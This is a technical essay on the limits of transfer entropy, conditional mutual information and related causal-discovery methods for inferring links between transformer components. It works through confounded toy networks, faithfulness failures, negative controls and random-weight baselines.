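The previous value of A and the current value of B both follow Zₜ₋₂, so they agree 82% of the time. B's own past reflects only older values of Z and does not help predict Bₜ. As a result, T(A→B) = 0.32 bits, even though setting A would never change B. In the other direction, Aₜ follows a value of Z that has not yet reached B, so B's past does not help predict it and T(B→A) = 0.

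The problem is not confined to examples built by hand. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) calculated transfer entropies for directed trees, networks in which influence branches outward, and found that without appropriate conditioning they imply many links that don't exist. (The paper's own measure, causation entropy, adds other recorded processes to the conditioning.)

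In a transformer, a feature of the prompt can be available to every layer from the start, but a component in layer 3 responds to it before a component in layer 9 does. When depth stands in for time, any confounded pair in different layers therefore looks like two components receiving a common driver at different delays. The asymmetry rule can't be tested properly there, because computing T(B→A) would require a state of A that comes after B, and A has none within the run. An analyst can either omit the reverse score, which makes all transfer run forward by construction, or use mutual information for both directions, which always makes the two scores equal.

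A high score can reflect a real but indirect influence. Wibral and colleagues note that if X affects Y and Y affects Z, a pairwise analysis will also show transfer from X to Z. Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, therefore holds that when analysts infer causes from data alone, "causal" can only mean causal relative to the processes they included.

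### Misleading scores with nothing hidden

In some systems, transfer entropy is a poor measure of influence even when the analyst has recorded every variable, so ruling out hidden common causes is not enough to make it trustworthy.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, discuss an example from Ay and Polani in which two binary processes, X and Y, each copy the other's previous value at every step. Both start at 0 half the time and at 1 otherwise. Each process depends entirely on the other, but Y's past already predicts Y perfectly, because the value Y receives from X is one that Y held two steps before. X's past therefore adds nothing, and the information-transfer score T(X→Y) is 0.

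To measure the influence of X on Y, Janzing and colleagues imagine cutting the connection and feeding its open end random values with the same distribution as X. The causal strength is the divergence, in bits, between the joint distributions before and after the cut. Before it, the previous X and the current Y always match, so two combinations have probability 1/2 each. Afterwards all four combinations have probability 1/4, and

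strength = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

They concede that the example is "somewhat unfair". No amount of observation could distinguish the swap from two processes that ignore each other and follow rules of their own, so no observational measure could get it right. They therefore let each copy go wrong with probability ε, which makes the systems distinguishable. Writing h(ε) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, their results are

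T(X→Y) = h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε)

strength = 1 − h(ε).

With a 10% copying error rate, transfer entropy is 0.21 bits and causal strength is 0.53. Reducing the error rate to 1% lowers transfer entropy to 0.06 bits but raises causal strength to 0.92. In a version with continuous Gaussian variables, transfer entropy stays at half a bit as the noise shrinks, while causal strength grows without limit.

Wibral and colleagues would not count a zero here as an error because, in their view, transfer entropy measures new information and was never an ideal tool for finding causes. They compare the situation to a cracked record on which the needle keeps repeating one passage. The sound still causes activity in the listener's ear, but that activity has become predictable from its own past, so transfer entropy is 0. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it does not justify treating a zero in a table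 of scores as evidence that one component does not affect another.

The opposite difficulty, a positive score that attributes too much to one source, appears in James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*. In their first example, X is a series of independent fair bits, and each new value of Y is 1 if the previous values of X and Y differ and 0 if they are equal:

Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁.

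The symbol ⊕ stands for this "exclusive or" (XOR) operation. Y's past alone gives no information about Yₜ, but adding X's past determines Yₜ completely, so T(X→Y) = 1 bit. This looks like a full bit passing from X to Y at every step, but X's past alone gives no information about Yₜ either. If the analyst had started with X's past and then added Y's, the same bit would have seemed to come from Y. The bit is present only in the two pasts together, just as a decrypted message depends on both the ciphertext and the key.

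Conditional mutual information behaves this way in general. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) shows that conditioning on a variable removes information that the variable shares redundantly with the source, but adds synergy, which is information available only from the two together. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and reject only its interpretation as the amount of information that flowed from X to Y. X does influence Y, since flipping one value of X would flip the next value of Y, but the 1 bit should not be attributed to X alone.

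In their second example, the score misses a real influence. X and Y are independent series of fair bits, and each value of a third series, W, is the XOR of their previous values. T(X→W) and T(Y→W) are both 0, because knowing only X or only Y leaves W equally likely to be 0 or 1. James and colleagues grant that such examples may seem pathological, but say that similar failures occur in Gaussian systems.

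A neuron that is active when exactly one of two earlier heads is active would behave like W if each head is active on half the prompts, independently of the other. Both heads would affect the neuron, but the two head-neuron pairs would rank last by score, possibly below hundreds of pairs that are related only through a common cause.

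## Why statistical adjustment does not settle the question

An epidemiologist who suspects a common cause adjusts for it. Stained fingers predict lung cancer in the general population, but not among smokers alone or non-smokers alone. An analyst of activations can adjust in the same way by replacing I(A;B) with I(A;B | S), where S is a set of other recorded variables, and keeping a link only if A still carries information about B once S is known. For this to work, S has to account for every common cause while leaving A free to vary, and recordings alone don't show whether a given S does both.

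### Causation entropy and "oCSE"

Sun and Bollt (2014), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, developed a measure around the choice of S, because transfer entropy compares only two processes at a time. They define the causation entropy from a process Q to a process P, given a set S of processes, as

C(Q→P | S) = H(Pₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Pₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Qₜ).

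If S is empty, the causation entropy from Q to P is the mutual information between Q now and P one step later. If S contains only P, it is transfer entropy with a history of one step. Adding other processes to S can remove false links. Sun and Bollt simulated a chain of oscillators, U → V → W, and found positive transfer entropy from U to W, although U acts on W only through V. Causation entropy from U to W, given V and W, was close to 0. In another of their networks, U had no influence on W, but W's earlier states fed into both U and V, and V drove W. Transfer entropy from U to W was again positive, and conditioning on V and W removed it.

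*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* gives a rule for choosing S. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the direct causes of a process are the smallest set of processes that together have the highest causation entropy into it. To find them, an algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the process with the highest causation entropy, given those already chosen, until no remaining process adds a significant amount. It then drops any chosen process that adds nothing once the others are known. To judge significance, the algorithm repeatedly shuffles the candidate's values in time and recalculates its causation entropy.

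S is built up gradually to keep it small. In simulations with 200 time points and about ten direct causes per process, conditioning each pair on all the other processes became extremely inaccurate once there were more processes than time points. The forward pass alone kept both missed and false links close to zero.

In the paper, oCSE stands for "optimal causation entropy", and *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) uses the same expansion for its software implementation. Mechanistic Validity's A07 page, which proposes circuits from conditional mutual information, expands oCSE as "observational Causal Structure Evaluation" in one place and "Observational Circuit Structure Evaluation" in another. Its procedure also differs, conditioning on all other possible influences on B at once instead of building up a small set, and using resampling instead of a shuffle test. Mechanistic Validity's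 C03 page lists the same script as a tool for transfer entropy, which conditions on something different from either. The theorem about optimal causation entropy therefore can't be used to justify an "oCSE" score computed on a transformer.

On the A07 page, Mechanistic Validity concedes that the scores cannot exclude unobserved confounders and offers them only as a way to pick candidates for intervention. Conditioning on everything is a strange choice even for this purpose. In the 12-layer transformer described earlier, a head in the last layer has 143 components in earlier layers, so testing one of them means holding the other 142 fixed. The page's example command uses 40 prompts, which is fewer than the number of components held fixed.

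### Four ways of adjusting, two networks

In the confounded network from the previous section, A and B each equal Z except for separate 10% chances of a flip. In the genuine network, B instead equals A except for an 18% chance of a flip. The table shows how the score I(A;B | S) changes with S, in bits:

| Conditioned on | Uncertainty left in A | Confounded network | Genuine network |
|---|---|---|---|
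| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A recorded copy of Z with a 10% flip | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Z itself | 0.47 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Everything A reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the imperfect copy, suppose that it equals 1. Z then equals 1 with probability 0.9, so A equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the confounded network, the same holds for B, and

P(A = 1, B = 1) = 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73.

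The other three combinations have probability 0.09 each. A and B have 0.68 bits of entropy each and 1.27 bits together, so they share 0.68 + 0.68 − 1.27 = 0.09 bits. In the genuine network, B equals 1 with probability 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.705, which gives it 0.875 bits of entropy. Once A is known, B still has 0.680 bits of entropy because of the 18% chance of a flip, so A and B share 0.875 − 0.680 = 0.195 bits. By symmetry, the results are the same if the copy equals 0.

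Next, suppose the analyst observes Z itself, and Z equals 1. In the confounded network, only the two independent flips still vary, so the score is 0. In the genuine network, B equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. B's entropy is 0.802 bits, and knowing A reduces it by 0.122 bits.

Adjustment works here if the analyst conditions on exactly Z. The evidence comes from the 10% of prompts where A differs from Z. There, B agrees with Z 90% of the time in the confounded network but only 18% of the time in the genuine one, where B follows A.

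Conditioning on too little leaves a false link. Adjusting for the output of a classifier that labels texts as French with 90% accuracy still leaves 0.09 bits of dependence between two components that don't affect each other. With 1,000 prompts, the test statistic G is about 126, well above the threshold of about 25 corrected for 11,298 possible links. This threshold is slightly higher than before because the test now estimates the dependence separately for each value of the classifier's label. A classifier with 1% errors lowers the false dependence to 0.003 bits, which a test on 1,000 prompts would rarely detect. With 10,000 prompts, however, G would be about 38, so collecting more data makes the remaining error easier to mistake for a discovery.

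### When the record determines A

Conditioning on too much erases real links. Let R be everything that A reads, which in the example networks is Z and the feature that sets A's flip. An ordinary network computes A from R without any randomness, so H(A | R) = 0, and

I(A;B | R) = H(A | R) − H(A | B, R) ≤ H(A | R) = 0.

Mutual information can't be negative, so the score is exactly 0. The argument doesn't depend on any property of B, so every link out of every component scores 0 once the analyst conditions on that component's full input, no matter how strong the link is.

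Statisticians would call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that each value of the supposed cause occurs at least sometimes among cases that match on the adjustment variables. The standard adjustment formula shows why they need it. With Z as the adjustment variable,

P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = Σ P(B = 1 | A = 1, z) P(z), summed over the values of Z.

In the confounded network, this is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and setting A to 0 also gives 0.5. In the genuine network, setting A to 1 gives 0.82 and setting it to 0 gives 0.18. The analyst thus obtains the correct effects without intervening. With R in place of Z, the sum runs over the four combinations of Z and the flip feature. When Z is 1 and there is no flip, A is always 1, so the data contain no prompts for estimating what B does when A is 0. Each of the other three combinations also lacks one value of A. More data would not fill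 these gaps, because Z and the flip feature together determine A in the network.

A07's formula has this problem because the residual stream also makes almost everything that A reads available to B's layer. With complete recordings, including the embeddings at every position that A reads, the formula would give 0 for every link. Any positive score in practice is due to gaps in the recordings or estimation errors.

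Rules that try several conditioning sets and keep the most cautious result have the same weakness. In *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025) count a variable as a cause only if its score stays positive for every set of other recorded variables, and they take the lowest score as its strength. They aim, among other things, to credit an exclusive-or relation to the pair of inputs and not to either input alone. In the genuine network, the lowest score for A is 0 if the record includes both Z and the flip feature.

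Their results also change with the input distribution. If Y is the exclusive or of X₁ and X₂, and both are fair bits, neither counts as a cause by itself. If X₂ instead equals 1 in 80% of cases, X₁ alone provides 0.28 bits of information about Y and counts as a cause, while X₂ alone still provides none. The function that computes Y is the same in both cases. Kořenek and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, which may be acceptable for a measure of predictive contribution, but someone who wants to know which components a neuron depends on would get different answers from different sets of prompts.

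### Independence without an absent link

Causal discovery algorithms need assumptions to draw conclusions about causal links from independence in the data. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, set out the two assumptions that connect a causal graph with the data. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of every other variable that it does not affect. Under faithfulness, the only conditional independences in the data are those that the graph implies. An analyst needs faithfulness to infer an absent link from independence, because the Markov condition only supports the reverse inference.

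The genuine network violates faithfulness because A and B are independent given R, even though its graph is R → A → B. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through a chain of this form for the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if some set of other variables makes the pair independent. PC wrongly removes the link between A and B because R makes them independent. It also removes the link between R and B, which is correct because R adds no information about B once A is known. B is left with no links, although it matches A on 82% of prompts.

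No causal graph is faithful to such data, so a better search would not find one. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show this in *Factored space models* for a list of numbers, its mean, and a noisy copy of the mean, which have the same structure as R, A and B. In any graph where A separates R from B and R separates A from B, nothing connects B to either of them. But B does depend on them, so no graph can match the data.

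*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between candidate circuits, concludes that no faithful graph exists over a neural network's activations, because each neuron is a function of the layer below. This is correct when successive layers are recorded completely. When recordings are incomplete, a faithful graph may exist, but the unrecorded variables may be common causes of the recorded ones.

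Treating a whole layer as one variable doesn't avoid the problem either. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that deterministic relations among a vector's entries can violate faithfulness within the vector while faithfulness still holds between vectors. Using whole vectors as variables may therefore work for climate fields, where neighbouring grid points are nearly identical. In a transformer, however, the residual stream before a layer determines the residual stream after it, so the relations between vectors are deterministic too.

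The theorem in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* relies on the same assumption, that every direct cause makes an observable difference whatever else the analyst knows. The paper's model also assumes that each process has its own random fluctuation and depends on nothing outside the recorded network. Under these conditions, a link that has a positive score with one suitable conditioning set has a positive score with all of them, so the choice of set affects how much data is needed but not the answer. In the genuine network, the choice does affect the answer, because A scores 0.12 bits given Z and zero given R.

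### Algorithms that allow hidden common causes

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) extends PC to data with hidden common causes. It does not assume causal sufficiency, but it still needs the Markov condition, faithfulness and reliable independence tests. Usually many causal graphs fit the same data, so FCI returns a partial ancestral graph, which describes all of them. On an edge between A and B, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A in any of these graphs. A tail at A means that A causes B, directly or indirectly, in all of them. A circle at A means that the data do not determine whether A causes B.

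Given only A and B from either example network, FCI returns an edge with two circles, A ○–○ B. The layer order excludes an effect of B on A, so the analyst can put an arrowhead at B:

A ○→ B.

The circle at A means that A may affect B, share a hidden cause with it, or both. This describes the evidence accurately, but it does not answer the analyst's original question.

FCI can do better with a further variable. Suppose the analyst records a feature W that affects A and is unrelated to the hidden Z:

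W → A ← Z → B.

W and A are dependent, as are A and B, but W and B are independent. If A affected B, then W and B would normally be dependent through A. Their independence is therefore evidence that A does not cause B, and FCI records this as an arrowhead at A. Averin and colleagues explain that this pattern of independence arises when two arrows meet at one variable, and that no chain or fork can produce it.

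The feature that sets A's flip fails as W in the example networks, although it seems ideal. Z is a fair bit, so A equals 1 half the time whether or not a flip occurs. The flip feature by itself therefore looks unrelated to A, and the algorithm removes a real link before it can use it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists such exclusive-or relations among the ways that linked variables can appear independent, along with deterministic relations and influences that cancel along different paths. The exclusive-or problem depends on Z being balanced, and the dependence would reappear if Z were 1 on 60% of prompts. Determinism is a harder problem, because adding R to the record makes A independent of everything downstream, however common each feature is. FCI, like PC, then deletes the links out of A.

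Some methods handle deterministic relations. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), one approach from 1996 leaves the deterministic variables out of the recovered graph, and later ones add tests to detect them. Leaving out the deterministic variables would remove every component of a neural network. The earlier methods that the paper reviews also assume no hidden common causes, so they do not cover cases with both deterministic relations and hidden common causes.

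Even where variables have noise of their own, confounded pairs are hard to identify. Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2026), in *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders*, choose the explanation of a dependence that gives the shortest description of the data. They must include the complexity of any hidden variable in that description, because an invented variable that copies X will always make X and Y conditionally independent. They treat a small difference between the description lengths for "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" as a sign of a possible hidden cause. They prove an upper bound on this difference that becomes tighter as the hidden cause's effects on the two variables become more similar. In experiments on synthetic and real data, their method could recover directed relationships, but they report limited success at distinguishing confounded pairs, particularly in graphs with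 more than two variables.

The example networks suggest one reason this is difficult. Their joint distribution doesn't change if A and B swap places, so the two directions are equally easy to describe in both the confounded and the genuine network. A rule that treats a small difference between the directions as a sign of confounding would flag both networks.

### The variation that coarse recordings leave

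An analyst might reply that determinism is a problem only for an idealised analysis, because in practice nobody conditions on everything a component reads. Recordings usually reduce each component to a single number, such as the size of its output, and these numbers don't determine A. This means that A varies among prompts that match on S, H(A | S) is above 0, and positivity holds for the recorded variables.

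The reply is correct about positivity. But A is still a function of R, so if A varies while S stays fixed, some feature of the prompt that S omits must also vary. In the table's row for Z, this is the feature that determines A's flip. The 0.12 bits in the real network are evidence of a link only if this feature affects B solely through A.

In a third network, B computes A's value from Z and A's flip feature, without reading A, and copies that value with an 18% chance of a flip. Every prompt gives the same B as in the genuine network, so the scores are again 0.32, 0.20, 0.12 and 0. Even a complete record of Z, both flip features, A and B would be identical. Yet setting A would change B only in the genuine network, because in the third network A and B are related only through their common causes, Z and A's flip feature.

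The limit is easy to see in factored space models, which Garrabrant and colleagues propose as an alternative to causal graphs. These models represent each variable as a function of independent factors, which here are Z and the two flip features. Their criterion for independence remains valid when some variables determine others, which is an advantage over graphs. B is a function of Z and its own flip feature in the confounded network, and of all three factors in the genuine network. But B is the same function in the third network as in the genuine one, so we can't tell from the factors whether B gets its value from A or recomputes it.

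The network's architecture sometimes rules out some explanations. A neuron in an MLP layer reads only its own position, so it can receive a feature of an earlier word only if an attention head has moved that feature there. If just one head could have done so, the dependence that remains after adjustment would be good evidence for a link. But a transformer usually has many such heads, and a component in a later layer can generally read what A read, because the residual stream carries it forward.

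Adjusting for a more detailed record also leaves less variation in A from which to detect its effect on B. Suppose the recorded variables predict A correctly on 99% of prompts in the genuine network. The score falls to 0.014 bits and G, with 1,000 prompts, falls to about 19, below the corrected threshold of 25, even though setting A would still move the probability that B equals 1 from 0.18 to 0.82. The false link in the confounded network scores more than six times as high after adjustment for a 90% accurate copy of Z.

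An analyst could create variation that originates only in A by adding random noise to its activation during the run, then check whether B varies with the noise. The noise does not come from the prompt, so no other component can have gotten it from there, but adding it is already an intervention.

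## Warning signs in recorded activations

Even without intervening, an analyst can look for signs that a common cause explains a score. The analyst can check the pattern of the scores, recordings on other prompts or networks, or the weights. Most of these checks can expose some confounded pairs but can also make a real link look suspicious.

### Published rules for reading scores

Mechanistic Validity gives three rules for reading transfer entropy. The first is that high transfer in only one direction means genuine flow, the second is that high transfer in both directions means shared input or confounding, and the third is that zero transfer despite high mutual information points to a common cause. Its Granger causality page repeats the second rule, and its *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* applies the first to another observational score. The rules are convenient because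 they need only two or three numbers per pair, but all three have simple counterexamples.

The one-way rule fails when a common cause reaches A one step before it reaches B. In the earlier example with delays, this timing difference gave 0.32 bits from A to B and 0 from B to A.

The two-way rule fails when two components affect each other. The two processes in Janzing and colleagues' example, which copy each other with a 10% error rate, have 0.21 bits of transfer entropy in each direction and no common cause. Such feedback can't occur within a single run of a transformer, but it can occur across tokens when the model generates text. The rule can also misclassify a one-way link. If the analyst conditions on no history, transfer entropy equals mutual information, so the genuine network has 0.32 bits in each direction and its link looks like shared input.

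The third rule also fails on the genuine network. If the analyst takes B's earlier state to be the residual stream entering B's layer, transfer entropy is 0 for every A, while mutual information is still 0.32 bits. An analyst following the rule would therefore attribute this real link to a common cause. The rule gives the right answer only if B's earlier state includes the common cause but excludes A's contribution, which is hard to check when nobody has identified the cause.

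A two-way score does signal confounding for at least one measure. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) calculates how far P(B | A) diverges from P(B | do(A)), and P(A | B) from P(A | do(B)). Without confounding, at least one of these divergences is zero, because influence runs in at most one direction in the paper's graphs. Both are 0.32 bits in the confounded network. In the genuine network the first is 0, because setting A to a value gives the same distribution of B as observing that value.

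This does not make the rule work for recordings, because the measure requires data from interventions. In a transformer, setting B never changes the earlier component A, so the second divergence always equals the mutual information. The test therefore depends on P(B | do(A)), which an analyst with only recordings doesn't have.

### Scores within classes of prompts

An analyst who suspects a particular common cause, such as language, can compute the score separately for French and English prompts. The sign of confounding is a drop to the level expected by chance, not just a large drop. In the example networks, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 bits even when the link was real.

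The estimated mutual information between independent components rises as the classes get smaller. If A and B are independent, the test statistic G averages about as much as its degrees of freedom, so the estimate averages about the degrees of freedom divided by 2N, in natural-log units, where N is the number of prompts. Sorting each activation into five bins gives 16 degrees of freedom, so independent components score about 0.01 bits on 1,000 prompts and about 0.12 bits on 100, which is as much as the genuine link scores within a class. An analyst who splits 1,000 prompts into ten classes should therefore shuffle B's values among the prompts of each class, recompute the score, and use the result as the baseline.

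Classes can also mislead if the analyst defines them by the model's answer, which selects on a common effect, or makes them so narrow that A never varies within them. If a score persists within classes divided by language, template and length, those three factors are less likely to explain it, but any cause that varies within the classes still could.

### Rebuilt and shifted prompts

When two features nearly always occur together, the analyst can write prompts that separate them. In the earlier example, A responds to legal vocabulary and B to numbered clauses, and contracts have both. A rebuilt data set would contain equal numbers of four kinds of text: legal and ordinary vocabulary, each with and without numbering. If A and B respond only to their own features, their score drops to 0.

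A real link can lose much of its score in the same way. Suppose A equals 1 when a text has legal vocabulary, and B equals 1 only when A does and the text also has numbered clauses. In the original texts the two features always occur together, so B equals A and they share 1 bit. In the rebuilt set, B is 1 on a quarter of prompts and has 0.81 bits of entropy. Knowing A leaves an average of 0.5 bits of that entropy, because B is 0 when A is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when A is 1. The score therefore falls to 0.31 bits, although the weights are the same and B still depends on A.

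Rebuilding the data set also can't help if both components respond to the same feature. If both respond to French, for example, no set of prompts can vary that feature for one component and not the other, so the dependence in the confounded network persists in any data set where the language varies. The new prompts may also be unusual enough to change how the components behave. Chat messages with numbered clauses are rare in ordinary text, so a low score on them may be weak evidence about how the components behave on contracts.

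A gentler approach is to change how common the suspected cause is and compare the relation between A and B across the two data sets. It is a mistake to compare only how often each component is active. If the share of French prompts rises from 50% to 80%, A equals 1 on 74% of prompts in both example networks, and B becomes more active in both too, reaching 74% in the confounded network and 65% in the genuine one. The more informative quantity is how often B equals 1 for each value of A:

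| Network | 50% French: A = 0, A = 1 | 80% French: A = 0, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.35, 0.88 |
| Genuine | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| Third network, where B recomputes A's value | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.82 |

In the confounded network, A only indicates which language a prompt is likely to be in, and how likely depends on how common French is. Raising the share of French prompts to 80% makes it more likely that a prompt with A = 0 is a French one on which A flipped. Among 1,000 such prompts, A equals 0 on about 260, and B equals 1 on about 90 of those. If the relation between A and B had stayed the same, the number would be about 47. An analyst can easily detect this difference without an intervention or a record of which prompts are French.

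The check cannot distinguish the third network, in the last row, from the genuine one. The relation between A and B is equally stable in both, but setting A in the third network would not change B.

The relation can also shift even when the link is real. If the second data set contains more of the feature that makes B flip, B's flip rate might rise from 18% to 30%, and the two probabilities would become 0.30 and 0.70. Reddy and Balasubramanian deal with this kind of problem by assuming that only a few causal mechanisms change between data sets and that the causal graph stays the same. A network's weights satisfy the second assumption. The first is doubtful unless the analyst built the data sets for the purpose, because two collections of text usually differ in many features at once.

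### Links that cannot exist

Attention heads in the same layer can't affect each other within a run, so any dependence between their activations must come from shared input, the selection of prompts or estimation error. The scores of same-layer pairs therefore indicate how high a score can get when neither head influences the other. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 792 same-layer pairs and 9,504 cross-layer pairs.

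Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, brought the idea into epidemiology from laboratory science, where researchers often leave out an experiment's active ingredient to see whether the result still appears. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, write that a valid control for detecting confounding must have no causal relation to the exposure or outcome under study and must be subject to the same biases as the relation of interest.

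In medicine, even the first condition, the absence of an effect, takes work to establish. Bots and colleagues recommend searching drug labels, textbooks, trials and case reports for any hint of an effect. In a transformer, the architecture guarantees that heads in the same layer don't affect each other, as long as the text is fixed in advance. However, the case for extending the method from patients to attention heads rests on reasoning from the architecture, and the medical literature doesn't show how well the method works on heads.

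Bots and colleagues also describe an approach by Schuemie and colleagues that uses the scores of many controls as an empirical null distribution, replacing the theoretical one that assumes no bias. The original study used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another, so 792 controls is a generous number. This baseline is a clear improvement on the chi-squared test, under which the confounded network's score of 0.32 bits would be overwhelmingly significant. If many same-layer pairs contain two detectors of French, they will also score about 0.32 bits, and the analyst will see that such a score is unremarkable.

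The 792 controls are too few to identify individual links. If no cross-layer pair had a real link and all pairs were exposed to the same biases, about 475 of the 9,504 cross-layer pairs would score above 95% of the controls, and about 12 would score above all of them (9,504 ÷ 793). The controls also aren't independent, because each head appears in 11 of them. Schuemie and colleagues get finer resolution by fitting a normal distribution to their controls. Mutual information can't be negative and its scores often have a long upper tail, so an analyst would have to transform the scores first and then trust the fitted curve far beyond the highest control.

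The second condition is the main weakness, because same-layer and cross-layer pairs differ in the input they share. Two heads in layer 9 read the same stream, divided by the same number in layer normalisation. A head in layer 3 and one in layer 9 read streams that differ by six layers of additions. Same-layer pairs may therefore share more input, in which case the baseline is too strict and hides real links. The baseline can be too lenient if the analyst pools all layers, since heads in the first layer share only the embeddings, while later heads also share what many earlier components wrote. Comparing the pair from layers 3 and 9 with same-layer pairs from those two layers would be fairer, but leaves only 132 controls. A cross-layer score above the baseline may also reflect indirect influence through the components in between rather than a direct link.

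Epidemiologists have similar doubts about their own controls. In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue that such controls may lack specificity for unmeasured confounding, because another bias can produce an association in the control, and sensitivity, because two opposing biases can cancel and hide the confounding. Penning de Vries and Groenwold also warn against assuming that the bias in the control has the same size, or even the same direction, as the bias in the relation of interest. Subtracting the average same-layer score from every cross-layer score would rely on this assumption.

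### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network with random weights is another baseline. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used a standard analysis to find spots in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content. They left out the correction for multiple tests to show that this common practice could produce such false results.

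*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a test for neural networks. The analyst computes a score on the trained network and on K copies with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (K + 1).

The experiments in the paper use probes, simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes could tell positive from negative reviews using any layer of the language model BERT, with accuracy well above guessing. Yet no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

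A third experiment tested how well the locations of places could be recovered from Pythia-160M's activations. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than this baseline, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

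For pairs of components, the corresponding check is to also compute the information-transfer scores in random copies of the network. Two untrained heads can correlate because both respond to the length of the text or to the current word. If the trained network's scores are no higher than those in the random copies, they are poor evidence of anything the network learned. The comparison should be between whole distributions of scores for the same two layers, because head 3 of layer 8 in a random copy has no special relation to the head with the same number in the trained network.

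A score above this baseline doesn't rule out confounding. Training can produce two good detectors of French as readily as it can produce a link between them, so both example networks would probably score above it. The random copies also contain causal influence, because untrained components still write to the stream and later components still read it. Changing A therefore usually changes B at least slightly, even without training. Comparing a score with this baseline tests for learned computation rather than for a link between A and B.

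### What the weights permit

The analyst can also inspect the weights to see whether B could read what A writes. If A adds s·w to the stream, as the MLP layer did in the earlier example, and B is a neuron that reads along direction v, A's direct contribution to B's input is s(v·w), apart from rescaling by layer normalisation. If B is an attention head, the analyst has to check separately what it reads for its queries, keys and values. A high score with a product near zero suggests that the dependence comes from somewhere else.

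No analysis of recordings can distinguish the genuine network from the third network, but this check can, because B has weights that read A's output only in the genuine one.

The product is rarely exactly zero. In a stream with 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, so "near zero" has to mean no larger than that. Even when the product is exactly zero, A can still influence B, because A's output changes the size of the whole stream vector and thus the divisor in layer normalisation, and because A can affect B through components in between.

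Large weights are the more misleading result. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer transformer's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. That many connections can't all be independent when they pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, and some are side effects of the compression. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

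Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. When the researchers instead ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions on real text, they could remove the bottom 70% while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats. Most of the connections visible in the weights therefore matter very little.

Two large weights can also cancel. One feature in the same model was strongly active only on line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from token positions. Position information also reached the feature through attention, and the sum of the two contributions was roughly constant. Someone who inspected only the direct weights would have concluded that position controlled the feature.

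Combining weights with recordings can help, because a large weight between components that are never active together can't do much. Transformer Circuits Thread notes that coactivation statistics can reduce the importance of connections between unrelated features. But if a common cause makes A and B active together, and the weight between them happens to be large, the confounded pair passes this filter. The weight then probably has some effect on B, but it is unclear whether that effect accounts for more than a small part of the score.

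### Agreement across bootstrap samples

In a bootstrap, the analyst repeats the analysis on samples drawn with replacement from the original prompts, each as large as the original set. Stability selection keeps only links that pass the threshold in most samples. Like the subsampling check described earlier, both procedures filter out links that appear by chance but not those due to confounding, because the same common cause is present in every sample.

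In both example networks, the estimate of mutual information from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.027 bits, so a bootstrap would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 bits. The corrected threshold for 11,298 possible links is about 0.015 bits, which is about 11 standard errors below the estimate, so almost every sample would confirm the link, even in the network where it is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which better statistics can reduce, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which better estimates of uncertainty do not resolve.

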